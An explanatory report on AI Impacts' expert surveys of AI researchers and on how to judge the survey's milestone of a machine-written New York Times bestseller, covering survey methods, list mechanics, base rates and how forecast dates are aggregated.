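# AI-written bestsellers and machine survey answers as milestones for human-level AI

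## The expert surveys and their creative and social tasks

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often predict when a machine will first reach a milestone, a named task whose completion someone else can later judge. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected such predictions from published AI researchers since 2016 through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). One of the survey's tasks, the bestseller milestone, is to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...".

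Language models are the machines that might meet such a milestone. These programs take a stretch of text and estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers run a model over very large collections of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve those estimates. They then train it further to follow instructions, which produces the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. One such model can attempt a novel, a school essay or a questionnaire. In 2016, when AI Impacts ran its first survey, each of those tasks would have needed a separate system.

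### Human-level AI and single tasks

"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning, so AI Impacts gives two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", where "unaided" means without human help beyond the initial instruction. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. For both definitions, AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

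An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two events to fall close together. Respondents in 2023 put them about 70 years apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) call the gap surprising and say they do not know what explains it. A forecast that moves by decades with the choice of definition is hard to use, and it is also hard to check before the event happens.

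Forecasters can check predictions about single tasks earlier than predictions about larger events. If researchers expect AI to do a task in 2035 and a laboratory manages it in 2026, that is some evidence about how far to trust their dates for larger events, though weak evidence when the tasks have little in common. Experts can still disagree widely about a specific task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 panel on the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are a short list of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at only 30 percent.

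Tasks also differ in how easy they are to score. In spring 2026, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80 percent of software jobs that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The median expert gave even odds of that happening by 2030. Anyone can check that forecast against the benchmark. The lack of an equivalent for judging whether a short story is "good enough" for a bestseller list causes much of the trouble with the ESPAI's creative tasks.

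For single tasks, respondents estimate when the task will become feasible. AI Impacts defines this as the point at which "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and tells respondents to ignore whether it would. The absence of a machine-written bestseller does not on its own prove a forecast wrong, because labs may not have tried to produce one. Feasibility can also come up to a year before the first demonstration, since the definition allows the lab time to do the work. A demonstration is much better evidence than the absence of one, provided that the machine did what the task description requires.

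### The four rounds of the survey

AI Impacts has run the ESPAI four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents in 2016. The second ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded.

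For the third round, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed. From the remaining 18,459 it received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, so each task forecast rests on around 250 estimates rather than the 2,778 responses that people usually quote.

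AI Impacts fielded the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.hu, it invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents that the same page lists for 2023. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, a long time in this field.

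With response rates of 10 to 17 percent, the sample may be skewed. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in 2023. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to give people with strong views on AI risk less reason to opt in. However, it linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have worked out the topic in more detail.

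Grace and colleagues then used public information to compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the others, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the base rate. They found no sign of strong bias in the results overall, and most of the traits they checked had no significant association with people's forecasts for HLMI. The shortage of industry researchers still matters for a question about language models, since companies build the most capable ones. The shortage may have worsened by 2024. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team thinks the sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

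Another limit is that the respondents are experts in AI research who, as Grace and colleagues note, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape the course of AI. A place on a bestseller list depends on publishers, publicity and readers' tastes, and AI Impacts did not select respondents for their knowledge of these. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. This counts against the suspicion that enthusiasts dominate the sample, but it also makes it unlikely that many respondents had thought hard about when a machine would write a popular novel.

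A separate survey from 2019 sometimes appears alongside these four, but it is not an ESPAI round. Zhang and colleagues sent it to 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part, or about 20 percent. Like the 2016 round, it covered HLMI, and two members of its team, Zhang and Dafoe, had also worked on the paper about that round.

### Four creative tasks and two social ones

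The 39 tasks in the 2023 survey range from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. AI Impacts carried over 32 of them from the 2022 survey and added seven. It kept every task from the 2016 survey, even if the team thought machines could already do it. Six of the 32 carried-over tasks concern writing, music or dealing with people. This report groups them as creative and social tasks, but the survey does not.

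| Task | What the machine has to produce | Standard in the task description |
|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | A novel or short story | Good enough for the New York Times best-seller list |
| Top 40 song | A complete song, as an audio file | Good enough to reach the US Top 40 |
| Song in a named artist's style | A song that could be the artist's own new work | Experienced listeners cannot tell the difference |
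| High-school history essay | An essay on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution | High grades, and a pass from plagiarism detectors |
| Phone banking | Telephone service, including one-off requests | As good as human operators, and no more annoying to customers |
| Questions with no settled answer | Answers in ordinary language to disputed factual questions | "Good" answers |

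The task descriptions do not state what the tasks are for, so readers have to infer what each one tests from the standard it sets. For the bestseller and the Top 40 song, that standard is popular success, whether or not critics admire the work. Both descriptions contain the words "good enough", however, which distinguish a work that could succeed from one that has. The song task is more demanding than it may look, because the machine has to produce a finished recording with voice and instruments, not just words and a tune.

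Imitating a named artist is a different skill from writing a hit. AI Impacts uses Taylor Swift as its example and experienced listeners as the judges. A machine could pass with a song nobody would buy if those listeners took it for hers, and it could fail with an original hit that didn't sound like her. A result on one of the two song tasks is therefore poor evidence about the other.

The essay is the most modest of the four creative tasks. It tests whether a machine can, without copying, write a school essay that satisfies a teacher. A plagiarism detector looks for borrowed passages, not for signs that a machine wrote the text, so an essay could meet the standard even if it were recognisably machine-written.

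Phone banking tests whether a machine can help callers who want different things. AI Impacts mentions one customer who needs a replacement card and another who is having trouble using part of the bank's website. The task also includes a condition about annoying customers, which is unusual in the list because it makes the customer's experience part of the standard. A system could therefore solve every problem and still fail because it exasperated callers.

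The last task calls for judgement where the evidence is incomplete. The examples are what causes the demographic transition (the shift from high to low birth and death rates), whether the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is extinct, and how safe it is to see a chiropractor. A good answer presumably sets out what people know and how sure they can be. AI Impacts does not specify who decides whether an answer is good, which makes this the hardest of the six tasks to mark as met or not met.

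Every task that AI Impacts added in 2023 rules out further human input once the machine has its instructions, but the descriptions of the six older tasks have no such condition. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a novel written by a model and reworked by an editor meets the milestone, without either of them misreading the description.

### Survey answers as a second test

Researchers have also tried using language models as simulated respondents. They describe a person or a group to the model, give it a survey question, and have it answer as that person or group would. This task has no established name as a milestone, so we will call it the "survey-answer test". The test is whether a machine can produce the answers that people would give to a survey.

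None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 ESPAI is of this kind, so that round gives no date to compare with a success or a failure. Portfolio.hu's account of the 2024 round gives dates for HLMI and FAOL but not for individual tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI Impacts has since added such a task.

The ESPAI task closest to the survey-answer test is answering questions that have no settled answer. The two are easy to confuse because both involve questions that people disagree about, but the survey-answer test is scored against what people say, mistakes included. If most people in a country overestimate how dangerous chiropractors are, a machine that repeats their view gives the right answer on that test but a bad answer on the ESPAI task.

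That standard has an advantage over "good enough to make it" to a list, because a researcher can put the same questions to real people and compare the two sets of answers. The comparison is complicated by the fact that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 ESPAI, half of the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year (the fixed-years framing), and the other half estimated the year at which a given probability would be reached (the fixed-probabilities framing). Grace and colleagues report that the first group's answers put even odds of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put them 17 years away. A machine standing in for those respondents would have to reproduce both results, each under its own framing.

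## What would count as a machine writing a bestseller

AI Impacts described the bestseller milestone to respondents in one sentence, with no notes on how to judge a result. A question's wording affects both the forecasts people give and how those forecasts can be checked later. Anyone who hears that a machine has written a bestseller has to work out what the sentence requires, and whether a place on the New York Times list is good evidence that the machine has met it.

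### The wording of the task

Because the text only has to be "good enough", a book can meet the milestone without ever appearing on the list. The short label in Grace and colleagues' published task descriptions is a novel or story that "could land" there. Another of the 39 tasks, playing poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", has a similar form. An excellent player can enter that tournament for years without winning, because the cards matter too. Similarly, a novel can be good enough for the list even if no publisher buys it, or if it is published and few people hear of it.

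The Times ranks books by sales and sets no standard of quality. The most natural reading of the milestone is that the text should appeal to readers about as much as the weaker novels that reach the list. Most novels on the list are not literary fiction, so a gripping thriller may be enough. *Success in books* (Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analyzed every title on the Times's hardcover lists between August 2008 and March 2016. Of the 2,468 fiction titles, 1,668 were genre fiction, such as thrillers, mysteries and romances, and the other 800 were general fiction, which includes most literary novels.

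The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes the task easier than it sounds, since it allows a leading lab up to a year of work and sets no budget. The lab could train a model on popular fiction, generate thousands of drafts and use a second model to choose among them. A dull novel from an ordinary chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the task isn't feasible.

The milestone allows a "novel or short story", so on a literal reading one good story would be enough, and a story of a few thousand words is much easier to keep consistent than a novel. But the Times ranks books, and stories normally appear in magazines or collections, so it is hard to say what would make a single story good enough for the list. Anyone who judges the milestone met by a short story should say that it was a short story, because many people will assume that the machine wrote a novel.

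The novel task also has no rule about human help, unlike the seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 and the older one on proving theorems, which the machine must do "autonomously". So a person could give the machine a one-line idea or a forty-page outline, and could publish the result unchanged or rewrite half of it.

Read strictly, the milestone requires the machine to work unaided, as in the definition of HLMI. This reading fits the purpose of the survey and the usual meaning of "writing" a book, which is producing its words. But human novelists have editors, and a ban on all editing would hold the machine to a higher standard than the people it is supposed to match. A reasonable compromise is to allow the help that a publisher would give a human author, such as copy-editing and notes on a draft. If a person devises the plot or rewrites whole chapters, the book is a joint work and much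 weaker evidence of the machine's ability.

### How bets and prediction markets word it

Other forecasters have chosen wordings that would lead to different verdicts on the same book. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, describes a bet on ten tasks between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

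One of the ten tasks is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with "little or no human involvement". The Pulitzer Prizes reward merit and not sales, so most of the thrillers on the Times list would fail this test. The machine also has to write both kinds of book. In other respects the bet is easier to settle than the survey task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and a task counts as feasible if it would take modest resources. They suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. As in the survey, a task can count even if nobody has tried it. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That figure is for the whole bet, so it is weak evidence about the books.

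Two other Metaculus questions concern the Times list itself. *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020) has a deadline of 2030. Forecasters put the chance at 52 percent in October 2025, when 270 of them had answered, and at 60 percent when 268 had. For *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), forecasters predict a date. In mid-2025 the median was March 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2034. By October the median had moved to October 2029. A range of more than seven years suggests little confidence, and fewer than 100 people had contributed to the forecast.

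Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money, has stricter wordings. For Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*, the AI must appear on the cover or title page as an author by the end of 2028. A book that an AI ghost-wrote for a human author does not count, but a human editor is allowed. The price in April 2026 implied a 34 percent chance, though only about two people had traded. (The creator of the question is itself an autonomous AI agent, called Terminator2.)

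An older market, Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, closed at the end of 2025 with the answer "no". It covered only the top five titles in each of 11 categories on the Times's web page, and it required a serious claim that an AI had written the book. A trader asked whether a book published under a human name would count if it later turned out to be mostly a model's work, and thought the market's wording ruled it out.

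| Wording | Standard for the text | Human help | Place on the list | Credit to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI bestseller milestone | Good enough for the Times list | Not specified | Not needed | Not needed |
| Marcus and Brundage | Pulitzer calibre, in the opinion of judges | Little or none | Not needed | Not needed |
| Manifold, by the end of 2028 | None beyond reaching the list | Editor or collaborator allowed | Any Times list | On the cover or title page |
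| Manifold, by the end of 2025 | None beyond reaching the list | Not specified | Top five in a category | A serious claim of AI authorship |

A market that requires the AI to be credited measures disclosure as well as writing ability. If publishers expect readers to avoid machine-written novels, they have good reason to keep the machine's name off the cover. A machine's novel could then be number one for a month and the market could still resolve to "no". The "no" at the end of 2025 therefore shows that no book near the top of a list was openly presented as AI-written, but it is weak evidence about what machines could write by then.

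The odds seem to depend on the standard, judging by related markets that Manifold listed in April 2026. Traders put a 75 percent chance on an AI being able to write a "passable" novel before 2028, 49 percent on one that could produce a full, high-quality novel from a prompt in 2028, and 32 percent on a best-selling work of fiction written entirely by an AI by April 2028. The gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of the standard, because the deadlines differ and markets like these can attract little trading. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that had published a set of forecasting questions, made the same complaint about an AI-created song in the charts, with estimates ranging from 5 to 80 percent depending on the criteria.

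### How the New York Times compiles its list

The New York Times publishes 11 weekly bestseller lists and five monthly ones, according to ArtsJournal's *How Do The New York Times Bestseller Lists Actually Work?* HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List* says that separate weekly fiction lists cover hardcovers, paperbacks, and combined print and digital sales, so a novel can reach one list and miss the others. Prediction markets also differ on how far down a list a book can place and still count. The closed market above counted only the top five places, whereas under the rules of Manifold's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list* (2025), any place in an online top 35 counts.

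The Times compiles its lists by surveying tens of thousands of bookshops each week, and it keeps their identities secret. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees standards for the bestseller team, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that the data cover most book sales in the country. According to Yucesoy and colleagues, the Times then weights the reported sales to represent all outlets nationwide. Outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation. The Hustle's *The Murky Math of the New York Times Bestsellers List* found that the method produces a different list from USA Today's.

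The Times has long excluded some kinds of books, such as textbooks, required classroom reading and perennial sellers, but these exclusions would not affect a new novel. A more relevant change came in January 2017, when the Times began to allow e-books sold only by Amazon, according to Cader (2017) in *NYT Promises Expanded Coverage of Comics and Graphic Novels*. People can self-publish novels on Amazon, so a machine-written book no longer has to be sold in shops to be eligible.

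No fixed number of copies earns a book a place. Yucesoy and colleagues matched the hardcover lists to BookScan, a commercial database of US print sales, and found that books had reached them with anywhere from a thousand to a million copies sold in a week. Most sold between 1,000 and 100,000. The lowest figures probably reflect errors or differences between the two sets of records. Sales of the top-ranked book also vary widely. On the list of 14 April 2025 in Publishers Weekly (2025), a trade magazine that compiles its own rankings, the leading trade paperback had sold 13,881 copies, while the leader on the 24 February list had sold 72,178.

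Competition from other books explains part of this. Sales rise sharply in December, so a book must sell more copies to make the list. *Grain Brain*, a non-fiction book by a neurologist, had its best sales in December 2013, yet Yucesoy and colleagues found that it dropped off the list in some of those weeks. A publisher could therefore improve a machine-written novel's chances of making the list by releasing it in a week when overall sales are low.

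Publishers and authors can also buy their way onto the Times bestseller list. In the 1960s Jacqueline Susann worked out which shops reported to the Times, sent her readers to them and bought copies of *Valley of the Dolls* there herself. *The Discipline of Market Leaders* was a business book whose authors, it emerged in 1995, had hired a firm to buy large numbers of copies. Laura McGrath, a professor who teaches the history of bestsellers, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the Times began that year to print a dagger beside books with bulk sales. The dagger is a warning, and the book stays on the list. Michigan Public (2019) pointed one out next to *Triggered*, by Donald Trump Jr. A company that wanted the publicity of a machine-written bestseller could presumably afford to buy the copies, so it is worth checking for the dagger.

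### Whether a listing measures the text

Even without bulk buying, a book's sales depend on more than its content. McGrath describes a "rich-gets-richer effect", in which being labeled a bestseller brings further sales. If that is right, small early differences in sales between two equally good books can grow into large ones.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this idea in 2006, in an experiment known as Music Lab. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 website visitors, who could listen to the songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the worlds could come only from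 chance and from the visitors' influence on each other.

The worlds produced different hits. One song ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers sorted the songs by downloads, which made popularity more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

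The size of the effect may not carry over to books, because Music Lab's songs were free and lasted a few minutes, while a novel costs money and takes hours to read. Music Lab also had no publishers or reviewers. But the same logic applies to books, since book buyers also see what other people are buying. A machine's novel could be as good as those on the bestseller list and still sell badly, for no reason that anyone could find in the text.

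Research on books also points to causes outside the text. In *Success in books* (2019), Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues, from the same research group as the 2018 study, tried to predict a book's sales before publication. The publisher was a strong driver of sales across all genres. The author's earlier sales were highly important for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's visibility mattered more for literary fiction.

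The text may still matter despite these results. Large publishers choose manuscripts they expect to sell, so the publisher's name carries some information about the writing. According to *Using Full-Text Content to Characterize and Identify Best Seller Books* (2022), the model also used data on the 10,000 top-selling books of a period. It can help explain why some strong sellers outsell others, but it is less useful for explaining why most books hardly sell.

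A machine has no earlier books or loyal readers, so it starts with none of these advantages unless a company provides some. Yucesoy and colleagues mention *Hush Now, Don't You Cry*, the eleventh Molly Murphy mystery, which reached the list on high first-week sales that it did not sustain over the year. Its readers presumably bought it because they liked the first ten. An equally good novel by an unknown writer might well have missed the list. About 26 percent of the hardcover fiction titles in the study stayed on the list for only one week, as one would expect if many relied on a similar initial rush.

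Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers argue the opposite in *The Bestseller Code* (2016). They trained a computer model on the texts of several thousand novels, without information on advertising or the author's fame. They report that it could tell New York Times bestsellers from other novels about 80 percent of the time, using features such as theme, style and the emotional shape of the plot. The 2022 study of full texts also cites earlier work that found measures of style effective at gauging the success of novels. These results suggest that the texts of bestsellers have some features in common.

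That claim is weaker than it may appear, because a model can spot bestsellers by learning to recognise the kind of book that big publishers promote, even if promotion is what sells them. Such a test also uses novels whose sales are already known, and bestsellers are far more common in it than in the shops. The strongest test would be to predict the sales of unpublished manuscripts by unknown writers, since a machine's novel would be in a similar position.

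The evidence supports treating reader appeal as a threshold for reaching the bestseller list. Texts that readers dislike rarely get there unless someone buys copies in bulk, and factors other than appeal decide which of the many texts readers would like get there. If a machine-written novel makes the list without bulk buying or a famous name to sell it, that is fairly good evidence that it was good enough, but missing the list is poor evidence that it wasn't, since many novels that readers would like also miss it.

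### The base rate

An ordinary book's chance of being listed shows roughly how poor that evidence is. A weekly list with fifteen places would have 780 places a year. The Week's *When bots write books* puts the number of books released in the United States in 2025 at more than 4 million. If a different book filled every place, about 1 title in 5,000 would reach the list.

The true figure for one list is lower because many books stay on it for more than a week. Yucesoy and colleagues counted 2,468 hardcover fiction titles over 410 weeks, or about 313 a year. At that rate, roughly 1 title in 13,000 would reach the hardcover fiction list. This is a slight overestimate, since their data include some books that ranked below fifteenth. The other fiction lists add more places, though often for the same books.

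The figure of 1 in 13,000 is good enough as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but both of its inputs are uncertain. The Week does not name a source for its count of books, and the number of places depends on how far down the list one reads. The count also includes cookbooks, children's books and other books that can't compete on a fiction list, so a novel's odds are better than the estimate.

A book's chance also depends on who publishes it, which an average doesn't show. About 3.5 million of the books The Week counted were self-published, leaving roughly half a million from publishing companies. If publishing companies' books took all 313 places, each would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance, and self-published books would have none. The real split is less extreme, but a machine's novel from a large publisher has a far better chance than the same novel uploaded to a website.

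At a rate of 1 bestseller per 13,000 novels, someone would have to publish about 9,000 novels to have an even chance of one bestseller. Machines could therefore write novels as good as the average human one for some time before one of these novels became a bestseller. The low rate also weakens the case for predicting success from text. If a tool that is right 80 percent of the time were applied to 13,000 manuscripts, of which one will reach the list, it would wrongly pick out about 2,600 of the others. A machine's novel that the tool picked out would still be very unlikely to become a bestseller.

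### Four questions to ask about a claim

A headline about a machine-written bestseller usually combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The ESPAI milestone requires that a machine wrote the text and that the text is good enough to be a bestseller. How much help the machine had and whether its role was disclosed affect how much the result proves.

1. Who wrote the text? The name on the cover does not settle this in either direction, because people can hide a machine's work or exaggerate it for publicity. Drafts and records of the exchanges with the model are the best evidence. Software that claims to detect AI writing is less reliable. The Week describes an aspiring novelist whose manuscript one detector rated as certainly AI-written, and then as entirely human after he deleted a few sentences.

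2. How much did people help? It matters who thought of the plot, who chose among the drafts and how much of the final wording an editor changed. Choosing is easy to overlook. If a person reads 200 machine-written novels and publishes the best one, the machine wrote every word, but human taste did part of the work.

3. Did readers know? Some people will buy a book because a machine wrote it, and others will refuse it for the same reason. Either reaction makes sales a worse measure of the text. The clearest result would come from readers who had no idea, which is also how blind tests work.

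4. Did the book reach the list, or does someone think it good enough to? For a listing, check which list it was, how high the book ranked, for how many weeks, and whether there was a dagger beside it. For a claim that the text is good enough, ask who judged it and which books they compared it with. A novel that holds its own against recent bestsellers from the lower half of the list would satisfy the survey's wording. One that only beats other unpublished manuscripts would not.

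## How the forecast dates are calculated and how they have moved

The date usually quoted for the bestseller milestone in the 2016 survey is 2049. This date was calculated, and possibly no respondent named it. The calculation turns each person's answers into a curve, combines the curves and takes a year from the combined curve. Combining the same curves by a different method moves the date by about nine years.

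### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent's answers for a task form three pairs of a year and a probability. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance that the task is feasible to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Under the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

To fill in the years between these points, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

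F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every waiting time. The shape, k, determines how the chance of the event changes over time. If k is 1, it is equally likely in every coming year, provided it hasn't happened yet. If k is larger, the chance is small at first and then grows, which suits a task that needs years of groundwork.

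A curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, so the software uses the shape and scale that minimize the total squared error (least squares). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that one person in the 2019 survey put the chance of a machine-written bestseller at 10 percent after 20 years, 50 percent after 70 and 90 percent after 120. These answers are evenly spaced, but a gamma curve always stretches further on the late side than on the early side. The fitted curve reaches 50 percent in 2086, three years before the person's own answer of 2089.

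Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2023 data before fitting curves to it. They removed answers from 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, since an event that has happened by one date has also happened by any later date. Where someone had typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, they subtracted 2023. They replaced answers such as "never" with 100 million years, and found that the exact number did not affect the results.

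A gamma curve also cannot represent the possibility that something never happens, because it always approaches 100 percent eventually. Zhang and colleagues note that some respondents may well believe in that possibility. The far end of any of these curves is therefore less trustworthy than the part near the respondent's answers.

### From many curves to one date

AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. These averages form a new curve, the aggregate forecast. The published date is the year this curve reaches 50 percent.

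This is different from averaging the dates people give. For example, suppose two forecasters both have curves with a shape of 1. These curves are exponential, and their formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the curve reaches 50%. One forecaster has an m of 5 years and the other an m of 45.

| Years from now | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average |
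|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 12.5 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 25 | 97% | 32% | 64% |
| 45 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50 percent after about 12.5 years, although the midpoint between 5 and 45 is 25. At 12.5 years, the early forecaster is already 82 percent sure, which adds 41 percentage points to the average, and the late forecaster adds the other nine. Neither of them would give 12.5 years as their own estimate.

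The result can be read as the view of someone who thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. That person would see a good chance that the event comes soon and a good chance that it takes many decades, which a single date doesn't show.

The aggregate date isn't always this close to the early forecaster's date. If both forecasters were almost certain of their own dates, the average probability would climb to about 50 percent around year 5 and stay there until about year 45. A third forecaster on either side could then move the aggregate date by decades, so the 50 percent point is least stable when respondents fall into two confident groups.

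Respondents who think the task will never be feasible also make the forecast date later. If one respondent in ten gives it no chance at any relevant date, the other nine must average 56 percent before the aggregate reaches 50 percent.

### Why the 2016 survey has more than one date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* used this method for the 2016 survey. The aggregate curve for the bestseller reached 50 percent after 33 years, which gives 2049. Zhang and colleagues later analysed the same answers and put the date at 2059. The dates differ because the two analyses combined the curves differently.

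Zhang and colleagues take the median of the respondents' shape values and the median of their scale values, then draw a single gamma curve with those two numbers. In the two-person example, both shapes are 1 and the median scale is halfway between the two scales, so the curve reaches 50 percent after 25 years, twice as long as under the averaging method.

They chose this approach partly because earlier research had found that it produces more accurate forecasts, and partly because outliers affect it less. They had originally planned to average the probabilities, so they also report results under that method. For the 2016 bestseller forecast, averaging gives 2049.5 and the median parameters give 2058.8. The averaged result closely matches the date in the original paper, which is good evidence that the difference in method explains the gap.

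The choice of method also affects how uncertain the forecast looks. Under averaging, the chance of a machine-written bestseller rises from 25 percent in 2030 to 75 percent in 2088. Under the median parameters, the same rise happens between 2043 and 2079. Zhang and colleagues' curve, which uses the median parameters, is steeper because it describes something like a typical respondent, while the average also includes the disagreement between respondents. The average is therefore the better measure of how unsure the group was.

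Another drawback of using the median parameters is that the median shape and median scale may come from different people. A gamma curve's average waiting time is its shape multiplied by its scale, so combining the two medians can produce a curve that matches no respondent's forecast.

A third date, 2046, appears in some accounts of the 2016 survey. It may come from the raw answers. Among people given the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 30 years, which gives 2046. That median is calculated without fitting curves, and it leaves out everyone who answered under the other framing.

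### How the framing changes the answer

People give later dates under the fixed-years framing, although the two framings should logically produce the same forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance within 20 years should say so whether the question specifies the 20 years or the 50 percent. For HLMI in 2023, the forecast was 34 years under the fixed-years framing and 17 under the other. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, comes from combining the two with equal weight.

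The effect is large compared with many of the changes between surveys, but it doesn't explain the change in HLMI forecasts from 2022 to 2023, because AI Impacts used both framings in both rounds. The fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was also shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in the 2022 survey.

Zhang and colleagues found a framing effect for human-level machine intelligence in 2019 as well. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts 57 percent shorter, but this appears to misread their regression. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so a coefficient of −0.57 means a reduction of about 43 percent. They also warn that none of the significant results in this set of regressions would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

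Nobody has established why the framing matters or which version gives better forecasts. One possible reason is that respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing are asked when the chance will reach 90 percent, which suggests that it eventually will, while sceptics in the fixed-years framing can give every date a low probability. If this is right, the gap should be largest for tasks that many respondents doubt a machine will ever do.

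The raw 2016 answers for the bestseller split in the same direction. The 15 people in the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 30 years for an even chance. The 12 people in the fixed-years group gave median probabilities of 1 percent within 10 years, 20 percent within 20 years and 62 percent within 50. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50 percent at about 41 years. The 11-year gap is a rough estimate because the groups are so small.

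The split is harder to measure in the 2019 data because Zhang and colleagues changed the fixed years for these tasks to 1, 5 and 10. Among the 17 people in the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance of a bestseller and 15 years for a 50 percent chance. Among the 18 people in the fixed-years group, the median probabilities were 8 percent within 5 years and 20 percent within 10. The groups nearly agree at 5 years, but the fixed-years group again looks more sceptical at 10 years, when a straight line through the other group's answers gives about 30 percent.

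Because the periods were shorter, much of the 2019 date is also extrapolation. About three-quarters of the fixed-years group put the chance within 10 years below 50 percent. Nobody asked them about later dates, so the date when their curves reach 50 percent depends on the gamma formula and their answers about the first decade.

Grace and colleagues do not report a split for the bestseller in 2023, but they have published the anonymised responses. With around 250 answers for each task, the 2023 responses would give a much better estimate than the two earlier surveys.

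### The bestseller date from 2016 to 2024

The table shows the years in which each forecast reaches 25, 50 and 75 percent. The decimals come from Zhang and colleagues' calculations and don't indicate how precise the forecasts are.

| Survey | People who answered | How the curves were combined | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 27 | Average of curves | 2030.4 | 2049.5 | 2088.8 |
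| 2016 | 27 | Median parameters | 2043.6 | 2058.8 | 2079.0 |
| 2019 | 35 | Average of curves | 2027.0 | 2034.8 | 2067.3 |
| 2019 | 35 | Median parameters | 2028.6 | 2034.1 | 2041.6 |

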